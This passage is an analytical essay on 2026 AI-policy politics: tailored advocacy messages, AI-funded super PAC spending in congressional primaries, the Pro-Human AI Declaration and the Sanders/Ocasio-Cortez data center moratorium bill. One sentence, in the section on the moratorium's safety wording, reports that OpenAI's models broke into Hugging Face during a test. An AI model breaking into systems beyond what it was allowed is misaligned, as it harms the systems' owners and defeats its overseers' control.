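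The clearest effects were on the movement and people close to it. Olvera observed that much of EA wasn't speaking up while the administration attacked it. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to discuss but takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats seriously, and fears that opponents will now dismiss every kind of AI safety as "doomer" delusion. If they do, the charge would hurt people who never shared the alleged goal. Part of the damage would come from the extinction warnings, which in Lambert's view pushed the debate towards its extremes.

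### When the charge is fair

A bait-and-switch charge is fair when a campaign hides its goal or its sponsor, or when its policy does little about the concern used to promote it. Having a motive beyond the one mentioned first is not in itself deceptive.

A campaign conceals its goal if it plans to count people's support toward a demand they haven't seen. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to slow down. If the organizers later presented those signatures as support for an immediate halt, the hidden-agenda charge would be fair, even if they sincerely believed a halt was necessary.

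A sponsor's identity matters when knowing it would change how a reasonable supporter judged the request, as it did for the child safety groups that left OpenAI's coalition. By contrast, readers of *Pacing the Frontier* knew that AI company employees had signed it, and they could look up the two organizers. A donor that once funded someone's former employer, as FTX did in Hedley's case, is too remote to require disclosure.

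| Campaign | Concealed goal? | Concealed sponsor? | Would the policy serve the stated concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No | No | Yes, if other countries cooperate |
| Humans First at its launch | No, both audiences heard about extinction | Partly, since organizers explained the sponsor's role when asked | Mostly |
| OpenAI's child safety coalition | Partly, since its later e-mails left out the ballot measure | Yes | Disputed by other child safety groups |

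Advocates are most likely to miss the last condition, because a campaign can fail it without hiding anything. In the example of the annual audit for AI developers, the advocate told a churchgoer about children who confide in chatbots. An auditor who checks only whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control would do nothing for those children. The churchgoer could fairly complain even if the advocate had disclosed every donor and mentioned extinction in the first sentence. The advocate could either have the audit cover chatbots' effects on children or give the churchgoer a different reason to support it.

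## Party-specific election spending in the 2026 primaries

Election ads often leave out the sponsor's policy. In the 2026 congressional primaries, groups fighting over AI regulation promoted one Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and one Democrat as an opponent of Trump and immigration raids. Few of their ads mentioned AI. Both sides, including the one that wanted stronger safety rules, advertised this way and set up separate committees for the two parties.

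### Two networks and their party committees

The committees are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light AI regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First, launched months later to counter it, wants stronger safeguards. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Republicans through Defending Our Values PAC, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart.

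Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) compile the federal filings of those two committees. The other spending totals in the table come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

| Committee | Network | Races | Election spending, 2026 cycle | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Democratic | $18.8 million | Leading the Future, $24.5 million; the investor Ron Conway, $0.5 million |
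| American Mission | Leading the Future | Republican | $16.3 million | Leading the Future, at least $15 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | Democratic | $16.0 million | Public First's lead super PAC, at least $3.3 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Public First | Republican | $7.9 million | The nonprofit Public First Action, $7.9 million |

Leading the Future gave each of its two arms $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and $10 million in the second, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Citation Needed lists $75.1 million in donations to the parent committee, almost all of it from Marc Andreessen ($25 million), Ben Horowitz ($25 million), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna ($25 million together).

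Public First's money is harder to trace. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, but Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its two donations may be used to influence an election. A restricted gift can still free other donors' money for ads. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and $20 million of that came from Anthropic. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its other donors, and it supplied about 94% of the money that Defending Our Values raised. The clearest link between Anthropic and the ads is the $3.15 million that its staff gave to the lead super PAC, including $1 million from Amodei.

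Although Transformer is sympathetic to AI safety, its *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this arrangement. In a complaint involving Leading the Future, Campaign Legal Center (2026) accused Think Big and American Mission of illegally concealing whom they pay by sending nearly all their payments through shell companies.

### What each party's voters heard

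The Texas Tribune (2026) and *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News report, describe ads from the early primaries.

| Sponsor | Primary | Message |
|---|---|---|
| American Mission | Republican, Texas 10th | Chris Gober is a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior" |
| American Mission | Republican, Texas 8th | Jessica Steinmann will support law enforcement, make life more affordable and advance "American innovation" |
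| Think Big | Democratic, New York 12th | Alex Bores's "tech company works for ICE", the immigration enforcement agency |
| Think Big | Democratic, Illinois 2nd and 8th | Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean voted for the Affordable Care Act |
| Jobs and Democracy | Democratic, New York 12th | "Right-wing billionaires" who "prop up ICE raids" want to stop Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy | Democratic, North Carolina 4th | Valerie Foushee is a progressive fighter on immigration raids and on holding Trump accountable |

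None of these ads mentioned AI by name, though the one for Gober mentioned technology investment to "defeat China". Defending Our Values also left AI out of its ads for two Texas Republicans, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz. In Tennessee, Public First Action chose a topic closer to AI, praising Senator Marsha Blackburn, then running for governor, for her work on child online safety, according to Wikiwand's *Public First Action*. A progressive reporter had questioned Blackburn's motives on that issue after the Humans First meeting in Manhattan.

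Leading the Future's ads promoted Gober in Texas as loyal to Trump and tied Bores in Manhattan to Trump's immigration policy because he once worked for a company that served ICE. The ads didn't contradict each other on the facts, but they appealed to opposing views of Trump. Public First did something similar when Jobs and Democracy praised Foushee for standing up to Trump and Defending Our Values supported Mealer, who told The Texas Tribune that she looked forward to working with his administration.

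This goes further than moral reframing, in which an advocate still argues for the policy they want. A voter who chose Gober because of Trump, or Foushee because of immigration raids, did not endorse any AI policy by doing so, so neither network can fairly present its victories as public support for its AI policy.

Public First also supported candidates who disagreed about AI policy. Jobs and Democracy backed Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat who wanted federal AI rules that left state laws in place. Mealer wanted "uniform regulations" and hoped to write the White House's AI framework into law, which would override state laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Public First Action lists state authority over AI among its priorities. Carson reconciles these positions by saying that overriding state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, according to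 CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Allred and Mealer could still vote on opposite sides of a less comprehensive bill.

The networks had an ordinary reason to avoid AI, which Blue Rose Research found ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). "We know AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind," Carson told NBC News, adding that worries about living costs and corruption were inseparable from AI. Groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment also campaign on whatever voters care about most. Trump is another standard subject. Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that over 70% of ads for Republican congressional candidates and 50% of those for Democrats mentioned him.

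Leading the Future and Public First sent politicians a message about AI even when their messages to voters didn't mention it. Leading the Future sends candidates a questionnaire and reviews their public statements before deciding whom to support. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who leads a push for AI regulation can expect attacks from Leading the Future and help from Public First.

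### Alex Bores and his old employer

Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. He ran for the Manhattan congressional seat held by the retiring Jerry Nadler. According to Bores (2026), Leading the Future announced him as its main target in November 2025 and three weeks later promised to spend at least $10 million against him.

It spent $8.2 million, and Think Big's ads attacked Bores for having worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data analytics company with ICE contracts. Wright reported for CNN that one ad claimed "ICE is powered by Bores' tech". According to INR Forum's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a repost of a Politico article, Bores helped lead Palantir's partnerships with the federal government during his last year and a half there. He says he never worked on the ICE contract and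 quit because he objected to it. His campaign sent Leading the Future a cease-and-desist letter.

Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir cofounder, was among Leading the Future's first backers. Think Big's filings don't list him as a donor, so any of his money spent on the ads must have come through the parent committee, mixed with much larger gifts. Still, a network that had accepted a Palantir founder's support was telling Democrats that Alex Bores, a former Palantir employee, was unfit for Congress. Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores* quotes two current and three former Palantir employees who considered the campaign opportunistic.

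Josh Vlasto, who works with both committees, replied that Bores was the hypocrite because he had spent years "inside the very systems he attacks", according to City & State (2026). A voter who opposes ICE could reasonably want to know about Bores's old job, regardless of who paid for the ad. But Vlasto's statement also criticized Bores's AI legislation and his "doomer supporters", so the network told reporters its real objection, which the ad had left out.

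Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million to support Bores. Its ad accused right-wing billionaires of trying to buy the seat, yet it spent about $5 million more on the race than Think Big did. Total spending in Bores's favor reached about $19 million, including money from other groups, one of them funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

Bores lost the June primary to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by about 5,000 votes. Lasher had suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies that supported him, according to Fortune (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". His attack on Bores was about funding rather than the content of the ads, and Public First had given him material for it by trying to help Bores.

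The result settled little about AI policy. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but Lasher, who won the nomination, also wanted AI regulation. He had co-sponsored Bores's AI bill, as The Information notes, and promised to pursue much the same agenda in Congress. Leading the Future supported the final version of that bill, the RAISE Act, after the governor had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties.

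It is unclear whether the money hurt Bores among progressives. Months before the vote, a reader who publishes a newsletter about data center politics commented at Transformer that many progressives had liked Bores while OpenAI's backers were attacking him, but felt neutral once Anthropic's network began to support him. That is one person's impression. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

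### Safety money against Nida Allam

In North Carolina's 4th district, Public First was the only major AI network that advertised. The incumbent, Valerie Foushee, had served on a bipartisan House task force on AI and co-chaired a Democratic AI commission that critics considered too close to the industry. Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, challenged her from the left. Allam had the support of Senator Bernie Sanders, Justice Democrats and the Sunrise Movement, the climate group from which Humans First had recruited a strategist.

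These were plausible allies for a campaign to regulate AI companies. Allam had signed a pledge for a nationwide halt to new data centers and opposed one planned in the district. Foushee had called for rules on data centers and didn't support that project, but she wanted local officials to decide on it. Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee, and its ad didn't mention the data center dispute.

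Allam made Foushee's sponsor, Jobs and Democracy, a campaign issue. The American military had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in its strikes on Iran the weekend before the March primary. The day before the vote, Allam released an ad saying that the money behind Foushee came from "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran", according to The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026). Jobs and Democracy had promoted Foushee as an opponent of Trump, and Allam used the group's connection with Anthropic to suggest the opposite.

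Foushee won by 49.18% to 48.22% in the unofficial count reported by Carolina Journal. Allam's side cared more about the source of the money than about the policy it was meant to advance. According to WUNC (2026), Allam responded, "The AI lobby just bought their first seat in Congress." The Intercept likewise described Foushee's supporters as "pro-AI groups", although Public First exists to oppose the industry's campaign for lighter rules and Foushee's statement promised to regulate AI.

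The newsletter writer who commented at Transformer predicted that well-informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" for helping to defeat Allam. The writer proposed that Anthropic's side only match the spending of OpenAI's side, dollar for dollar. Under that rule, Public First would have spent nothing against Allam and about $8 million on Bores. It would have missed a chance to support Foushee, but Allam could not have complained about AI money in her race.

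Nobody can tell whether Public First's money decided the race. Foushee led by 0.96 points, and each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the ads could account for her whole lead if they moved just 0.48% of voters from Allam to her. That is plausible, but many other factors could have had an effect that large. Allam received nearly $2 million in outside support, according to Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee*. Another group, linked to a donor to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent $600,000 for Foushee in the last week, according to Washington Examiner's *Rep. Valerie Foushee declares victory in competitive primary with recount likely*. Foushee was also the incumbent and had the support of the state's governor.

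Votes shifted toward Allam late, as one would expect if the attack on Foushee's funding worked, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Foushee did much better among people who voted early or by mail, most of them before Allam's ad about Iran appeared. Allam led among in-person voters in Wake County, where a developer had proposed a data center. But early voters may differ from election-day voters in age and habits, and the strikes on Iran could have helped Allam without any mention of Anthropic.

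### What the results can show

Both networks backed the winner in most of their primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC. Public First had taken part in 11 races and lost only with Bores. These records are weak evidence of the ads' effect, because the networks mostly supported incumbents and other favorites. In the unusually expensive New York race that Bores lost, Lasher had been expected to win and received $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

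According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and 42% of that concerned Bores. After the primaries, they largely avoided contested races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune tally of November's closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side lost. In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's network had spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname shows that leaving AI out of the ads doesn't always keep it out of a race, though Graham may have lost for other reasons.

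Most voters probably didn't know who was behind the ads. In an April poll for Politico, only 9% of Americans had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. The polling firm, Public First, is unconnected to the super PAC of the same name. Respondents most often named oil and gas groups as the biggest spenders in the midterms, which was wrong. Awareness may have been higher in Manhattan, where the spending became news, but an ad there carried the name Think Big, which even fewer people may have recognized.

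Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports that, in hypothetical contests, people were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules. This suggests that disclosure would hurt Leading the Future more than Public First. But the poll described the groups by their goals, while Allam described Public First by its connection to an AI company. Public First wants stricter AI rules and is funded by an AI company, so both descriptions are fair, but voters could react to them very differently. No published poll seems to have compared the two.

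The experiments on mistargeted appeals suggest there would be a penalty if Texas Republicans saw the ads for Democrats, or Democrats saw the ads for Republicans. The primaries don't test this, because few voters in either party are likely to have seen both sets of ads. The people who knew about the whole network were mostly candidates, reporters and activists. Public First's known losses were among these people, and even the evidence for those losses is mostly criticism.

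Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, later accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development", according to Transformer. The report doesn't link his complaint to Allam's defeat, though it is consistent with progressive anger over that race. Sanders himself kept warning about extinction, and discussed it at length while introducing a bill to halt data center construction, a few weeks after the candidate he had endorsed lost to one backed by AI safety money. He still agreed with AI safety groups about the risk, but that didn't commit him to supporting their candidates or bills.

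## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the data center moratorium bill

On March 4, 2026, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Teachers' and actors' unions and evangelical leaders also endorsed it. Three weeks later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop building AI data centers until Congress regulates AI. The bill responds to many of the concerns raised in the declaration, but no Republican in Congress is known to support it.

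### Agreement without shared reasons

Sociologists would call the declaration an attempt at frame bridging, which means linking frames that are compatible on some issue but belong to people with no connection to each other. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), by David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford, introduced the term. A parent who fears companion chatbots and a union member who fears automation may both distrust AI companies without having met, and an organizer can bring them together with one description of the problem. The paper distinguishes this from frame extension, in which a movement takes up causes that are incidental to its own goal but matter to the people it wants to recruit, as when an AI safety group starts campaigning about electricity bills.

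People who come together this way don't need to agree on everything. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case while holding different theories of why. He also described the reverse, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), arguing that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could support the same policies without settling which worry matters more.

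Legislators vote on particular bills, so allies can pass a bill they support for different reasons. If they agree only on a principle, they still have to negotiate a bill.

### The meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel to finish the declaration. The institute's event page, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), dates the meeting January 26 to 28, but *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) places it in early January. Guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included union officials, clergy, bereaved parents, and staff of both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen corporate interests dominate other conferences.

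The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), reports that participants wrote the text in several workshops and the New Orleans meeting then ratified it. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it but missed the meeting. Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the declaration. The final version has 33 principles. The newspaper Dawn counted 34, probably because a draft listed the principle on honesty about AI's capabilities twice.

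Most of the declaration's appeals to different audiences are in the preamble, which the institute wrote itself. The preamble accuses AI companies of a "race to replace" people as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and in making decisions. It adds that an influential fringe wants to alter or replace humanity itself. Different readers can recognize their own concerns in this list: chatbot companions for parents, lost jobs for union members, the fringe for Christian critics of transhumanism, and loss of control for AI safety advocates. Geoffrey Miller, Joe Allen and Humans First signed the declaration. Unlike Miller's speech to conservatives, the text doesn't blame liberals for any of this, so a liberal could sign it too.

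The list of supporters was broad, but slightly less so than the group that met. Neither the Heritage Foundation nor the American Civil Liberties Union is listed among the organizations that signed. The institute first counted the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, as a supporter, then corrected the entry to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

### Which principles would settle a vote

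Richardson writes in *Keep the Future Human* that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, opened the meeting by asking for actionable progress instead of abstract ideals. Some of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) meet that standard.

The ban on legal personhood for AI would settle a dispute over whether AI systems may own property or appear in court in their own name, because it commits every signatory to opposing a bill that would allow either. An evangelical might oppose the bill because they believe that only God creates persons, and a consumer lawyer because they expect companies to blame their machines for accidents. Like Sunstein's judges, they could agree on the outcome without discussing their reasons.

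The principle on superintelligence is nearly as firm. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it. A signatory could not consistently support a bill that let companies build it next year under license. But the principle doesn't specify who would measure the consensus, or whether governments should enforce the ban by inspecting laboratories, rationing chips or stopping data centers.

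The principle that AI's prosperity "should be shared broadly" would do little to settle how to share it. The Economic Security Project, which signed the declaration, promotes guaranteed income and tax credits, while Miller, who also signed, had attacked universal payments in his speech to conservatives. Both can endorse broad sharing and still take opposite sides on almost any bill meant to achieve it.

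The declaration's principles sometimes conflict. It says that companies should not exploit children and that people should have power over their personal data. Supporters of age checks for chatbots can cite the first principle, and opponents can cite the second. The declaration also calls for rigorous oversight, which supports an annual audit of AI developers but leaves open who may read the findings.

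Some signatories noticed these gaps. The Project Liberty Institute added a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they become policy. Polling can't fill the gaps, because the institute asked voters about its principles and not about bills. In its March poll, 69% of the 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, but the result doesn't show what they would accept as proof.

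### What the moratorium would stop, and until when

The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is much more specific. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers from the day it became law, including projects already under way. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts, whatever its use, that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Existing data centers could keep running, but they might not be allowed to replace old chips, because the bill doesn't define upgrading.

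Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The table compares these conditions with the declaration.

| The bill's condition | Closest principle in the declaration | Does the principle commit a signatory to the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | Independent review of highly autonomous AI, and safety testing of chatbots | Partly, since it doesn't require government approval of every product |
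| Policies prevent job losses, and AI companies' wealth reaches the public | Broadly shared prosperity | To the goal, but not to a policy |
| New data centers don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change | None | No |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a data center | Democratic support for decisions about AI's role in society | Unclear, since a national majority could overrule a town |
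| Data centers receive no government subsidy | No bailouts for AI corporations | Partly, since a tax break is not a bailout |
| Data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards | None | No |

A signatory could therefore oppose the bill without breaking any promise. The declaration doesn't mention data centers, electricity or climate change, the subjects its religious conservative and progressive signatories would probably have found hardest to agree on.

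The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have laws that cover everything on the list, so the ban would probably apply to allies as well as to China.

### How the sponsors described the danger

At the press conference on March 25, Sanders warned that AI would affect "even our very survival as human beings on this planet", according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. In the joint announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez talked about surveillance by ICE, sexually explicit deepfakes and rising electric bills. She also mentioned "the existential harm AI poses to our society", but Transformer took "existential" to describe those very bad problems, not to warn that everyone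 might die.

The contrast became sharper in June, when Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version. The joint announcement had warned of products that threaten "the future of humanity". Her office's summary of the same provision, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaced those words with "long-term economic and social stability". But the House of Representatives' text of the act (2026) keeps the original phrase and also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

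This is tailoring by emphasis, and anyone who read the bill could find what the summary left out. The choice matters most to AI safety advocates, who have to guess what Ocasio-Cortez would keep if she had to compromise. Transformer expects Sanders to hand her the leadership of left-wing populism, and asks whether any concern about safety will remain when he does.

Sanders varied his emphasis too. In February he praised Denver's local moratorium in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, which began with land, water and electricity costs before giving his other reasons. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticized the moratorium as AI safety policy. Its author later told a reader in the comment section that it was "pretty revealing" how Sanders's public message led with electricity, the environment and jobs while the bill opened with quotations about extinction.

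Omaar (2026), an opponent of the bill, argued in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* that the variety of reasons showed opportunism, because the sponsors had started with the moratorium and then "cast a net of disparate fears". Sanders did propose a moratorium months before the bill, but his fear of extinction seems to predate that proposal. According to Asterisk, he wrote to President Reagan in 1982, as mayor of Burlington, that nuclear weapons could "destroy all life on the planet".

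### Objections from people who wanted AI slowed down

Transformer called the bill poorly thought out because it never defines "safe" or "effective", and criticized it for offering no route to an international treaty. If the United States stopped building, AI development could move to countries with weaker rules, and Transformer considered the export ban a stopgap at best. It quoted Nat Purser, who described the bill as a "progressive policy grab bag" that applies one solution to many distinct problems.

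The wording on safety is also weak because it doesn't address dangerous models that a company runs internally. It would let construction resume only once the government was approving AI products before their release. Four months after Sanders introduced the bill, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule that applied only at release might not have prevented that.

The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*, written by a moratorium supporter who lives in a rural North Carolina county, objects that the bill relies heavily on wealth redistribution, job displacement and climate justice. Local opponents talk about water, land, electricity and who gets to decide. The author thinks rural Republicans and progressives can act together because both believe people should decide what they have to live with, and warns that the bill could make the movement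 feel like "someone else's cause" to conservatives.

Better wording would solve only part of that problem. The sponsors could open every speech with local control, one of their conditions, but a Republican who read the bill would still find the union jobs and the climate test. Officials in both parties were already restricting data centers without such conditions. Grist (2026) reported that in June the Republican governor of Texas urged lawmakers to regulate data center development aggressively. New York's Democratic governor wouldn't say whether she would sign a one-year state moratorium.

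The left didn't agree on the bill either. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) welcomed the resistance to data centers as the start of a working-class coalition that many on the left had "always dreamed of". Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) called blocking data centers a tempting shortcut. Both essays call for more public control over AI, so in this case people with the same reason disagreed about the policy.

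### Where the declaration's signatories stood

One signatory of the declaration, the Demand Progress Education Fund, has a clear connection to the bill. Demand Progress' *Stop dangerous billionaire-funded AI data centers!* asks people to petition Congress for the moratorium. The petition cites energy prices, the electrical grid, water and the environment. It doesn't mention extinction or government approval of AI products, so someone who signs it to protect a river also endorses government approval, perhaps without having heard of that demand. The environmental group Food & Water Watch (2026) supported the bill because of energy costs but isn't on the declaration's list of organizations.

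No signatory is known to have campaigned against the bill. No position from Bannon, Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck or the Institute for Family Studies appears in coverage of the bill, and most of the other signatories also seem to have been silent. Their silence could mean disagreement, but many signatories are small businesses or foreign groups with no reason to comment on an American bill. Others may have seen little point in taking sides. Understanding AI quotes a forecaster who put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero".

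Congress was hardly more interested. The House version began with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. The Jerusalem Post later counted 14 Democratic lawmakers supporting it, and no Senate cosponsor for Sanders. Progressive wording doesn't fully explain the lack of Republican support, since nearly all of Sanders's own allies in the Senate held back too.

The gap between the declaration and the bill did little visible harm to the coalition, which is not known to have lost any members over it. But the gap limits what the Future of Life Institute can claim. Its communications director, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing". Of the four, only Sanders is known to be fighting for this moratorium, though the others may share some of his fears.

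### Leicht's case against a broad movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, predicted this kind of difficulty months before the New Orleans meeting. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* starts from the premise that most people who want AI regulated don't want it because of catastrophic risk, so a movement has to recruit them through jobs, the environment, inequality or dislike of technology companies. Research by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group, supports that premise. It found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

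Leicht argues that people then commit themselves to specific demands, and that changing a demand can feel like betrayal. But AI safety policy has to keep changing because the technology does. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits and point to the number of deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht compares this with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind one demand. Its organizers couldn't transfer that support to another cause.

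Leicht expects neighboring causes to take over such a movement because they offer simpler demands and more visible results. Transformer quoted him as saying that environmental and labor groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies", so safety advocates will lose when the partners have to choose. He also warned that opponents would use any organized movement to discredit spontaneous support. He thinks the public opposition that helped persuade 99 senators to reject a ban on state AI laws in 2025 worked because it looked genuine. The attack on Humans First nine months later bore out his warning, at least on the right.

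The declaration and the bill only partly fit the prediction about larger partners. The Future of Life Institute convened the meeting behind the declaration and wrote its preamble, and the declaration puts human control first and includes a ban on superintelligence. Two populists wrote the moratorium bill, which makes safety one of several conditions but lists it first. Ocasio-Cortez left humanity's future out of her summary but kept it in the bill. She may have left it out because she cares more about surveillance and deepfakes, not because of pressure from larger groups.

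A small group can have influence if its partners can't win without it. Suppose a moratorium has 53 votes in the Senate and needs 51, ignoring the filibuster and a veto. Twenty-eight senators support it mainly because of jobs, 20 because of electricity bills and five because of catastrophic risk. Without those five, the moratorium fails with 48 votes, so they can insist on government review of AI products.

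They have much less influence later. If Congress then passed a law that kept electricity bills down, the 20 senators who cared about those costs could join the 47 opponents and repeal the moratorium with 67 votes, even if no one had begun to review AI products. The conditions in the Sanders bill wouldn't prevent this, because a later Congress can repeal them. Leicht's warning therefore matters most for a policy that has to last after the larger partners get what they want.

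### The case for trading support

Leicht would rather have separate groups that each speak for one constituency, as Encode does for young people. He is also skeptical of the benefits of a broader movement, and in *Seductive Salience* he questions whether getting Sanders to talk about AI safety counts as a win. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that a pause in AI development wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might.

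Transformer shares many of these doubts about the coalition but is more pessimistic about the alternative. It considers it optimistic, if not naive, to bet on strong technocratic rules in the current political climate, and suggests that taking advantage of AI populism may be the only way to get any attention for existential risk. McCoy, while still at Humans First, told Transformer that people who worry about present harms may still "believe in Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

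The newsletter writer who commented at Transformer about the primaries proposed explicit trades in which safety advocates would support some of the populist left's demands and the left would take catastrophic risk seriously in return. In the writer's view, Sanders can talk about extinction without sounding like an AI salesman because he also talks about environmental concerns that many safety advocates find unimportant. According to Understanding AI, a moratorium bill might serve both sides, since it would give local opponents an immediate halt to construction, and the conditions for lifting it would give safety and labor groups something to bargain with.

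Trades can lose support on both sides, however. Brian Merchant, who writes about workers and automation, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left", some of whom regard such warnings as industry hype. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a London protest in February that the safety group Pause AI had organized with a left-leaning group. He felt afterward that he had supported general hostility to technology companies and that the other side wasn't cooperating in return.

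A trade also requires a partner who can keep their side of it. Residents who stop a data center in their own county may have no further interest in AI, and the developer may build elsewhere. Understanding AI describes a developer that withdrew a project from Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar one about a hundred miles to the north. Sanders and the leaders of unions or environmental groups can at least promise to include a safety clause in the next bill, and safety advocates can see whether they keep the promise.

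One advantage of open trades over tailored messages is that an advocate doesn't have to argue from the ally's reasons. Understanding AI considers fears about data centers' water use greatly exaggerated, and some safety advocates agree. Those advocates could still support a county's right to refuse a data center and explain that they want help with government review of AI products in return. Residents might decline the offer, but they would know what the advocates wanted from them.

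## Federal AI bills: from opposing preemption to drafting rules

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal audits of the leading AI developers in exchange for a three-year limit on state AI laws. Many of the groups whose support the two needed had worked together a year earlier to save those laws, but these groups had never had to agree on what a federal law should contain.

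### Why 99 senators voted the same way

The earlier fight was about preemption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Most opponents noticed the ban only after that vote.

They had different reasons to object. Child safety advocates such as Angela Paxton wanted to keep state laws that protect children. According to Woolf, seventeen Republican governors wrote that they supported the package and American AI dominance but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. The AFL-CIO (2025) warned senators about worker surveillance, firing by algorithm, automated manipulation of wages, and deepfakes. The unions that signed its letter included Actors' Equity and the American Federation of Musicians, whose members AI can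 imitate. AI safety groups needed states to act because Congress had passed nothing on catastrophic risk, and the ban threatened bills such as New York's RAISE Act.
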